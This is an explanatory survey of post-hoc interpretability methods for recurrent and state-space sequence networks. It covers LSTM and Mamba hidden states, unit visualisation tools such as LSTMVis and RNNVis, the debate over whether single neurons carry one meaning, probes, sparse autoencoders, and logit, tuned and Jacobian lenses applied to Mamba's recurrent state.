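# Post-hoc explanation of recurrent and other sequence networks: hidden states, token importance and distillation into simpler models

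## How sequence networks store what they have read, and what it means to explain them afterwards

A sequence network is a neural network that reads its input one item at a time, such as the words of a review, the voltage readings of an electrocardiogram or the fault codes that a car logs over its life. It then computes an output, such as a label, a warning or the next word. Until the late 2010s the usual design was the recurrent neural network, or RNN, which keeps a list of numbers and updates it with each new item. This list is the network's only record of the earlier items. Training determines what the numbers represent, but a printout of them shows only a few hundred unlabeled decimals.

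Post-hoc explanation is the attempt to account for a trained sequence network without altering it. How this is done depends on how the network stores what it has read.

### The hidden state

An RNN for text first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector $x_t$, where $t$ is the token's position. It then computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state, and each of its coordinates is a hidden unit. The network applies the same function, with the same learned weights, at every step. In the simplest version, this function is $\tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$, where $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of constants, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The network computes its output from the hidden state alone. To predict the next word, it multiplies $h_t$ by another matrix and converts the result into probabilities.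 A network that classifies a whole review typically does the same with the last hidden state.

Whatever the first word contributes to the final output passes through every hidden state in between, and each step mixes it with other information. The order of the units in the hidden-state vector doesn't help explain what they store. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) point out in *LSTMVis* that the network makes no use of this order, so neighbouring units may be unrelated.

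Plain RNNs lose early information quickly, because every step pushes the entire vector through the weights and the tanh again. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which changes only through gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector coordinate by coordinate (written $\odot$):

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
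i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate sets how much of the new candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the result is passed to the hidden state.

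*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) uses the example review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". Suppose a trained LSTM has one cell-state unit that rises with praise and falls with complaint, starting at 0 (all the numbers here are invented). At "pizza" and "is", the input gate stays near 0, so the unit doesn't change. At "good", the input gate opens to 0.9 and the candidate is 0.8, which adds 0.72 to the unit. The word "but" expresses neither praise nor complaint, yet training can produce a forget gate that drops to 0.3 when it appears, which leaves 0.22. "Service" and "is" don't change the unit; presumably another unit registers the change of subject. "Extremely" doesn't change it either, but it alters the rest of the hidden state. Because the gates at the next step depend on $h_{t-1}$, this can strengthen the response to "slow".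 At "slow", the input gate opens to 0.9 with a candidate of −0.95, and the unit falls to about −0.64. If the output gate is fully open, tanh(−0.64), or about −0.56, passes into the hidden state, and the output layer turns it into a negative label.

"Good" added 0.72 to the unit, of which 0.22 remained. "But" added nothing, yet without it, and with the other gates held as they were, the unit would have ended near −0.14 instead of −0.64. Anyone designing a method to score each word's importance has to decide how to score "but".

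Real LSTMs are much messier than this. They have hundreds of units or more, often in several stacked layers, and training doesn't require any single unit to track praise. Strobelt and colleagues report that earlier studies found some interpretable patterns but also significant noise. In their own experiments, they found cell states easier to work with than hidden states.

### State-space models and transformers

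State-space models, a newer recurrent design, make the update linear. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write it as

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is what the layer puts out. In Mamba, a widely used family of these models, the coefficients depend on the current input, so a layer can still respond to "but" by keeping less of what came before. They do not depend on the layer's own previous state, however, and that allows an expansion:

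$$s_t = B_t x_t + A_t B_{t-1} x_{t-1} + A_t A_{t-1} B_{t-2} x_{t-2} + \dots$$

Each past input to the layer has its own term, and the product of the $A$'s in front of it determines how much of that input remains. An LSTM's cell state expands in a similar way, but its gates and candidates depend on earlier words through $h_{t-1}$, so the terms do not separate by word. In Mamba, the separation holds only within a layer. A Mamba model stacks dozens of layers, and in those above the lowest, the input $x_t$ already carries traces of earlier tokens.

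In Mamba-2 the matrix $A_t$ shrinks to a single number between 0 and 1, which works like a forget gate shared by the whole state. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, describe how the model computes this number from a step size, $\Delta_t$, that varies with the token. A large step size makes the layer forget faster and weight the current token more heavily, while a small one leaves the state nearly as it was. The price of this simplicity is that some easy-looking tasks are out of reach. One is parity, deciding whether a string of bits holds an odd or even number of ones. A multiplier between 0 and 1 can only shrink what the state holds. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers, which can also rotate it, so that one 1 can turn the state half a circle and the next can turn it back. On arithmetic tasks of this sort Mamba-3 came close to perfect, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. (Mamba-3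 also adds a term for the previous input, $x_{t-1}$, to the update above.)

Besides its state, a Mamba model stores information in the residual stream, a separate vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Wang and Reid describe the residual stream as specific to one token and the state as a compression of everything up to that token.

Transformers, the design behind most large language models, also have a residual stream but no compressed state. For each token they store a pair of vectors, a key and a value, in every attention layer, and keep them until the text ends. To process "slow", an attention layer compares it with the stored keys of all the words so far and takes a weighted average of their values. The vectors for "good" are still available unchanged, regardless of the "but" in between. Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text and computation grows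 with its square, whereas a recurrent state stays the same size however long the text is.

That saving is why recurrence has come back. Transformers are still the industry standard in 2026, according to Lahoti and colleagues. But at 1.5 billion parameters, a small size for a current language model, their best Mamba-3 variant beat a transformer by 2.2 percentage points in average accuracy on language tasks. At larger scales, developers mostly mix the two designs, because a fixed-size state tends to lose exact details that attention can look up. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August (NVIDIA, 2026), interleaves Mamba-2 layers with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. It also includes a small number of attention layers. The model has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them at a time, and accepts up to a million tokens.

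Kimi K3, from the developer Kimi, is a far larger case, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, which is closely related to state-space models. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced this component, describes the component's memory as that of an RNN and reports that a hybrid containing it outperformed full attention in fair comparisons. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026), K3 is essentially that hybrid scaled up from 48 billion parameters.

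Methods for explaining recurrent states are therefore still relevant, though in a hybrid model they cover only part of what the model stores. Wang and Reid read the recurrent state and residual stream of Nemotron 3.5 together, but they call even this joint reading incomplete because it leaves out the stored keys and values of the attention layers.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is post-hoc if someone produces it from a finished network without changing the network. A model with a built-in explanation shows why it gave its answer through its ordinary working. Ming and Qu divide the field into these two groups. They count decision trees and logistic regression as models with built-in explanations, along with RETAIN, a recurrent network for patient records whose attention weights mark the clinic visits that counted most, and their own ProSeNet, which classifies a sequence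 by comparing it with a few stored examples.

Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on networks that somebody else has trained, and they do not reduce accuracy, since the predictions still come from the original network. But a separate procedure produces the explanation, so the explanation and the prediction can disagree. Ming and Qu warn that post-hoc explanations can be incomplete or inaccurate about the original model's reasoning. They were arguing for a rival approach, which builds the explanation into the network, but the concern is valid regardless. Their approach does not entirely remove the problem either. ProSeNet measures similarity by the distance between the encoder's hidden states, so a person can see which stored example was closest but not why.

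Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one prediction, for instance that "slow" pushed the pizza review towards negative. A global explanation describes the network's behaviour over many inputs, for instance that complaints after "but" outweigh praise before it. It is easy to generalise from a local explanation to a global one, but this is usually a mistake, because "slow" may count against a restaurant in this review and in its favour in a review of slow-cooked lamb.

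An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the network computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. The two differ whenever a network reaches a sensible answer by an odd route. Suppose that most of the training reviews containing "but" were negative, and that the trained network relies on this and barely responds to "slow". Nearly every reader would accept an explanation that highlights "slow" and see one that highlights "but" as a malfunction, although only the second is faithful. Asking people which explanation they prefer therefore measures only plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires changing the network or its input, for example by replacing "slow" with "fast" and checking whether the output changes. This test also needs care, since an edited sentence may be unlike anything in the training data.

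Ming and Qu sort the post-hoc methods for sequence networks into three families, and the grouping still fits the newer architectures:

- **Hidden-state displays** plot the hidden units as the network moves through a sequence. They assume that single units, or small groups of them, track something that a person can recognise and name.
- **Token importance** gives each input token a number for its contribution to one output. It assumes that an output divides into shares for separate tokens, an assumption that "but" already strains.
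- **Distillation** fits a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. It assumes that a model which gives the same answers also reveals something of how the network reaches them.

Explanations can misrepresent a network at different stages. A display of hidden states plots values taken directly from the network, so any error lies in how a person interprets them. An importance score or a surrogate model is a new calculation, which can itself be unfaithful to the network before anyone interprets it. The methods also differ in which inputs they cover. Token importance explains the output for a single input, whereas a surrogate may imitate the network on all inputs or only on those close to a given one.

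### Who wants the explanation

Different users need different things from these explanations. After meeting with a natural language processing group and a computational biology group, Strobelt and colleagues defined three user roles. Architects design new networks or adapt existing designs, and want to compare what the variants have learned. Trainers apply a known design to their own field of expertise, such as bioinformatics, and want to observe what it learns from their data. End users, the largest group, run a pretrained network on new data. They may know nothing about training, and mainly want to explain a result and find the problem when something goes wrong.

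The scheme leaves out the person a prediction is about, such as a patient whose records go into a risk model. Ming and Qu do consider that person when they cite European rules on a "right to explanation" for predictions about individuals as one reason for the demand for transparent models.

Strobelt and colleagues designed LSTMVis, a tool for exploring hidden states, for network architects. They added trainers as intended users after feedback on the first prototype, and left end users for future work. The choice makes sense because architects and trainers can use what they find to change the network. If it relies on the word "but", an architect can change the design and a trainer can collect different reviews. An end user can distrust the label on one review, but can't change how the network will label the next.

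## Displaying hidden units as they change over a sequence

The most direct way to explain a recurrent network is to plot its hidden units. An analyst runs the trained network over a text and saves the hidden state or cell state at every token, giving a table with a row for each unit and a column for each token. The analyst then displays one row along the text, for instance by colouring each character by the unit's value there. The aim is to find units whose values rise and fall with something a person can name, such as quotation marks.

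A layer of 512 units running over 300,000 characters produces about 150 million values, so someone has to choose which units and passages to display. Interpreting the display then assumes that single units carry meaning, that the network uses the pattern a person sees, and that the displayed passages are typical.

### Units for quotes, brackets and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace*, which is almost pure English prose, and in the source code of the Linux kernel, which is full of brackets, comments and indentation. They then coloured the text by the value of one LSTM cell-state unit at a time, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

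One unit's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line break, so it showed the position in the line. Other units switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one rose with the depth of indentation. During training, the correction signal reached back only 100 characters, yet the quote unit stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such units develop on short passages and then also work on longer ones.

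A small minority of the units were readable. The paper doesn't give a percentage, but its first author informally estimated about 5% for networks of this kind.

To check that the networks benefit from long-range memory, Karpathy and colleagues compared them with n-gram models. These predict the next character from counts of what followed the same few characters in the training text, so they can't use the fact that a quotation opened 100 characters ago. The best recurrent network had a lower loss than an n-gram model using the last 20 characters, at 1.077 against 1.195 on the novel and 0.84 against 0.889 on the code. They call this weak evidence, because their n-gram method was designed for words. The types of character on which the network did better are more informative. These were line breaks in the novel, which come about every 70 characters, and brackets and white space in the code. For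 closing braces, the LSTM was barely ahead when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its lead grew as that distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

This result fits well with the line-length and bracket units, but it is about whole networks. Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off the line-length unit to see whether the network got worse at predicting line breaks.

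Their error analysis also puts the readable units in proportion. They counted a character as an error if the network had given it a probability below 0.5, which made 42% of the characters in the novel's test text errors for the best LSTM. They then removed the errors type by type:

| Type of error | Share of the best LSTM's errors |
|---|---|
| Avoidable by better use of the last nine characters | 18% |
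| In words that had appeared shortly before | 6% |
| In words rare or absent in the training text | 9% |
| First character after a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |

The shares depend on the order in which the errors are removed, and the remaining errors fit none of these types. The second row reflects a weakness with repeated words. If the network failed to predict "Mary" the first time, it nearly always failed in the same way the second time, although a name that has just appeared is likely to appear again. A network with 1/26 as many parameters made about 44,000 more errors, and 81% of these extra errors were of the short-range type in the first row. The larger network's advantage was therefore mostly in short-range prediction. The units that make the best pictures track long-range structure, so they may be a poor guide to where a network's accuracy comes from.

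### Starting from a passage

Looking through units one by one is slow, and it favours patterns that the analyst already has in mind. In LSTMVis, which Strobelt and colleagues released in June 2016, the user instead picks a passage. The software finds the units that are active there, then other passages where the same units are active.

The display is a parallel coordinates plot. Each unit is a line across the words, and its height at a word is its value there. An early prototype used a heatmap, a grid with one row per unit and colour showing the value. The team dropped it because people read position more accurately than colour, grids become unwieldy with many units, and neighbouring rows look related even when they aren't.

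Suppose the user marks the words "a little prince" and sets a threshold $\ell$ of 0.3. LSTMVis selects the units that stay at or above the threshold throughout the marked range, from word $a$ to word $b$:

$$S_1 = \{\, c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b \,\}$$

Here $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit $c$ at word $t$. Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves fewer units. The user can also require that a unit be below the threshold just before or just after the range, which excludes units that are always on. For every candidate passage elsewhere in the data, LSTMVis then forms the corresponding set $S_2$ and ranks the passages by how many units the two sets share. It lists the top 50 with annotations such as parts of speech. If nearly all of these passages are noun phrases, the user can hypothesize that the selected units together track noun phrases.

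Strobelt and colleagues first tried this where they knew the answer. They trained an LSTM on an artificial language of nested parentheses, up to four deep, in which every digit states the current depth. Selecting the start of a fourth level brought up several units that were on only at that depth. (A finite automaton could describe such a language too, with one state per depth.)

Strobelt and colleagues next examined a network with 650 units per layer, which they had trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, and selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases. But the tool is designed to show the 50 best matches, and they say it can't confirm a hypothesis. So, outside the tool, they computed the set of active units for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated collection and plotted the results, which showed the two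 kinds of phrase separating. Covering the whole collection largely addresses the concern about hand-picked examples, at least for groups of units.

In networks trained on text and DNA, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found individual units that they could interpret, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. But in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, individual units switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and off when it resolved. Interpretable units seem to be more common where the data repeat regularly.

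LSTMVis can also display data with several values per step. A researcher used it on a network that predicted where proteins bind along a stretch of DNA 2.3 billion base pairs long, and the team added tracks to show the predictions for seven proteins in parallel beneath the hidden units. The researcher noticed that one layer was using very few of its units and that another showed artefacts from a badly aligned component. Neither discovery required interpreting individual units, so displays may be more dependable for finding faults like these than for finding concepts.

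The plot becomes hard to read above about 500 units, a small number even for networks of that time. About 5,600 people visited the website in its first week. After 300 days, around 400 programmers had bookmarked the code and over 95 had copied it to modify. But only about 10% of visitors tried the online demo, and most of them used only the examples from the introductory video. These figures show that researchers wanted such a tool, but give little evidence of whether it led them to correct conclusions.

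### Averaging a unit's response to a word

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, began from the finding that almost every word changes almost every unit, and that each unit responds to many words. Their tool, RNNVis, therefore summarises responses over a whole data set. The response to a word is the change it causes in the state, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. Because this change depends on the preceding text, RNNVis averages it over all $N_w$ occurrences of the word $w$:

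$$\hat s(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

The result is a vector with one expected response per unit. To describe a unit, RNNVis lists the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative. For LSTMs, it uses the cell state instead of the hidden state.

Averaging removes the problem of unrepresentative examples, but it can hide a word whose effect depends on context. In the pizza review, "but" cut the praise unit from 0.72 to 0.22, a response of −0.50. If a review opened with a complaint that left the unit at −0.72, the same forget gate would bring it to −0.22, a response of +0.50. When both kinds of review are equally common, the expected response to "but" is zero, and the word never appears in the unit's description. RNNVis also plots the spread of responses, where "but" would show up as a wide band. Using a separate view that follows single sentences,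 Ming and colleagues found that one network's response to "though" was more negative in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than in the same sentence with its halves swapped.

RNNVis gives an overview by arranging the expected responses in a table of units against words and grouping both at once, a technique called co-clustering. This pairs each group of words with the group of units that responds to it most. In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, prepositions such as "with" and "for" fell into one group and "would", "could" and "should" into another, although the network was not trained on grammar. Two units both responded to "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. A search for high values, as in LSTMVis, would find only one of these units at a time.

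In another case study, the display led to a better network. Ming and colleagues had trained a small network with 50 units on Yelp reviews, and noticed that the group of negative words lacked obvious ones such as "bad" and "worst". They checked the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, and the missing words appeared in the display. The display gave only a clue about where to look, and fixing the problem required the training data and the ability to retrain.

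Four experts later explored the two networks in RNNVis, and all of them correctly guessed which was more accurate. This is modest support, because four random guesses would all be right one time in sixteen, and all four experts judged the same pair.

The method averages over repeated occurrences of the same input, so it requires inputs that recur exactly, as words do. Sensor readings and sound rarely do, so they must first be sorted into categories. Ming and colleagues therefore limit RNNVis to text.

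### The sentiment unit

The best case for single units comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They spent a month training an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then ran labelled reviews through the network and fitted a simple classifier to its final cell state, and one unit stood out under a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero.

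On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The unit's final values formed two clearly separate peaks, one for positive and one for negative reviews. Both results cover a large set of reviews, whereas Radford and colleagues chose the coloured examples in the paper from 100 reviews with especially high contrast.

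The small gap between the two accuracies means that the unit is nearly sufficient for classifying sentiment, but other units may also store it. Testing this would have required removing the unit and fitting the classifier to the remaining 4,095.

Radford and colleagues tested whether the network uses the unit by holding it at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. At +1 the network wrote praise, such as a review that began "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote mostly complaints. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The paper prints a few samples for each setting and gives no success rate. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than coloured text, because changing the unit changed the output in the direction its name implies.

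The network stores sentiment because it helps predict what a review will say next, but they don't know why it uses a single unit. They suggest that the gates may be responsible. Each unit has its own gate values, so one can stay constant while the others change. If sentiment were spread over many units, all their gates would have to stay open together.

Without an intervention, a pattern that people can name may mean very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using the standard statistics of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for neural networks with random weights. Comparison with an untrained network would suit hidden-unit displays too. An untrained recurrent network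 still mixes recent characters into its state, so some of its units will probably rise and fall with spaces or capital letters. Counting its nameable units would show how many to expect by chance.

### Whether single units are meaningful

For some years the standard view has been that most units have no single meaning. Anthropic (2023) describes many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Researchers who accept this explanation usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert the neurons' activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

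In 2026 several groups argued for going back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the boldest claim in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B and counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. By this preliminary estimate, roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that many apparent mixtures are one job that has broadened. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts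 as one thing.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to mix unrelated concepts if judged only by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a piece of knowledge can be spread over many neurons even if each has one meaning.

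Researchers disagree about how much reading this saves. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Fully explaining one token in the largest model would therefore mean reading hundreds of thousands of neurons, however clear each one is. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure.

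All these results concern neurons in transformers and don't carry over directly to recurrent units. A transformer computes its neurons afresh for each token, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A recurrent unit passes its value on to the next step, where it feeds every gate, so its effect can depend on the rest of the state for as long as the text continues. Recurrent networks of the kind discussed here also have far fewer units. The network with the sentiment unit has 4,096, while the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, based on inneratom-ai's figures. Each recurrent unit therefore has to represent more, either several unrelated concepts, as superposition implies, or one broader concept, as Cammarata would expect.

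The old estimate that 5% of recurrent units are readable could be low because the units really are mixed, or because people in 2015 looked only at where a unit was active and not at what it did to the output. In transformers, such figures have risen a lot. Cammarata recalls that an OpenAI project in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and credits the rise since then to better tools and newer models. Only an audit of recurrent networks could settle whether better tools would raise the figure for recurrent units too.

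## Translating hidden states into words and concepts

If a network spreads a concept over many units, no plot of a single unit will show it. An analyst can instead decode the whole state vector by feeding it into a second calculation whose output people can read, such as a yes-or-no label, a list of words or the original text.

### Probes and reconstructions

The simplest decoder is a probe, a small classifier trained on saved states. To find out whether an LSTM tracks negation, an analyst runs it over labelled sentences, saves the hidden state $h_t$ at each word, and fits

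$$p(\text{negated}) = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, while the network stays fixed. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the state contains information about negation. The sentiment classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted to their review network was a probe.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. A network that labels restaurant reviews might retain the name of the city because nothing in training removed it. A probe for cities would then succeed even if the city never affected the label. A flexible probe can also compute things that the network doesn't. If the state stores "not" and "good" separately, a probe with several layers can learn to combine them into "negative". Each probe also measures only the one concept that a researcher specified, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026)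 point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to recover the entire text from the hidden state, which avoided having to choose a concept to look for. They ran a text through a pretrained Mamba model with frozen weights, then copied its final state into a second Mamba model, the decoder, which they trained to reproduce the text. They used a separate decoder for each length from 4 to 256 tokens. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between original and reconstruction (100 would be perfect) fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256.

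Numbers suffered most. Hossain and colleagues define a token's omission rate as

$$1 - \frac{\text{occurrences in the reconstructions}}{\text{occurrences in the originals}}$$

In 256-token stretches of news text, the error rate for numbers was 50.8% in the smallest Mamba model and 22.7% in one with 1.4 billion parameters. Tweets in African American English and names of organisations were also recovered with more errors than comparable text. The kinds of token Mamba lost most often tended to be rare in its training data. Hossain and colleagues also report that tokens at the start of a text were lost up to six times as often as those at the end, although they state the reverse in the caption of their plot.

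These figures reflect both the hidden state and the decoder. The decoder is a language model, so it can often write "States" after "United" even if the hidden state no longer encodes the word, but it can't guess a number this way. Guessing may therefore explain part of the gap between numbers and other words. The larger model also had a larger decoder, so its better result on numbers doesn't prove that its hidden state holds more of them.

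### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

Other methods first search the states for groups or features, then name them. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *MEME*, sorted an RNN's hidden states into clusters. They named each cluster after the class of most of its members, or "uncertain" if no class clearly dominated. One of their networks used two days of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Three clusters gave the names "healthy", "sick" and "uncertain", but a fourth repeated one of these, so the method can find more groups than it has distinct names for.

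Sparse autoencoders propose thousands of features without any labels. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, used them to ask whether Mamba and a transformer form the same concepts. They took residual-stream vectors from the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, a small transformer, over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. This gave 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. They scored each pair of features by the overlap between the sets of tokens, $A_m$ and $A_p$, at which the two were active:

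$$J(m,p) = \frac{|A_m \cap A_p|}{|A_m \cup A_p|}$$

They then matched every Mamba feature with its highest-scoring Pythia feature. They called a pair aligned if it scored above 0.35, and 99.98% of the Mamba features met this threshold.

That percentage is weak evidence that the two models' features match. Even the best pair scored only 0.41, meaning that its two features were active together at 41% of the tokens where either was active. Nagaraj and colleagues set the thresholds after seeing the scores and leave a baseline from random pairs to future work. That baseline matters because the score expected by chance depends on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features would score about 0.33 if each were active at half of all tokens, but about 0.005 if each were active at 1%. Pythia's larger set of features also gives every Mamba feature more chances of a match. All the features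 come from the residual stream, so the comparison leaves out the recurrent state, where Mamba differs most from a transformer.

### Reading a vector as vocabulary

Someone still has to work out what each sparse-autoencoder feature means. Lenses avoid this step by using the model's own vocabulary. At its final layer, a language model normalises the residual-stream vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two operations to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. It needs no training, but it assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, it worked well in late layers and produced mostly noise in early ones.

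The tuned lens corrects for this by training a map for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction, but this training rewards predicting the final answer over showing intermediate steps. On one question that required the model to identify Mars and then answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the layers and moved "Mars" down the list of predicted words.

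Gurnee and colleagues calculate the correction from the model itself. Let $r_{\ell,t}$ be the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to it shifts the final-layer vectors at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these shifts, with one slope for each pair of coordinates. The Jacobian lens averages it over token positions and 1,000 prompts, then uses the average to carry a vector into the final layer's coordinates:

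$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial r_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial r_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(r_{\ell,t}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, r_{\ell,t})\big)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging matters because the slopes on a single prompt also reflect how a concept is used in that text. The average keeps the vector's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

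The lens can show only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing to read.

A recurrent state has its own size and coordinates, so $W_U$ can't decode it directly. In a very small model, the model's other weights can help convert the state into a readable form. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer Mamba model that recalls pairs. For example, after "A 6 B 3", the correct response to the query "B" is "3". The raw state showed no clear pattern, but multiplying it by the model's input and output weights gave a table of keys against values in which the stored pairs stood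 out. In a deep model, many later layers transform the state's contribution, and an average derivative can approximate their effect.

### Lenses on Mamba's recurrent state

Wang and Reid extended the Jacobian lens to recurrent states by differentiating with respect to the state $s_{\ell,t}$, flattened into one long vector:

$$J^{s}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial s_{\ell,t}} \sum_{u \ge t} r_{\text{final},u}\right]$$

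The sum covers the current and later tokens, so it includes effects that travel through the layer's own future states. Lenses were fitted to the states and residual streams of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and two variants of Mamba-3, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages cut to 128 tokens. These models have 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters.

For the test they used six sets of prompts from Gurnee and colleagues, 551 prompts in all. Each requires a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the answer, such as an intermediate sum, a planned rhyme or the correct spelling of a mistyped word. The score depends on the concept's best rank in any layer's readout. It is 1 if the concept always comes first and 0 if it never reaches the top 100, while a concept that always came tenth would score about 0.5. Mamba-2 gave these results:

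| Task | Residual stream | State | Both combined | State with shuffled coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

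The state scored higher than the residual stream on all six tasks. The shuffled state has as many numbers as the real one, so size doesn't explain the state's lead. Poetry was hard to read from either source. In the other models, the best state lens won on four or five of the six tasks. These scores measure whether the lens finds the concept, but the model may still give a wrong answer.

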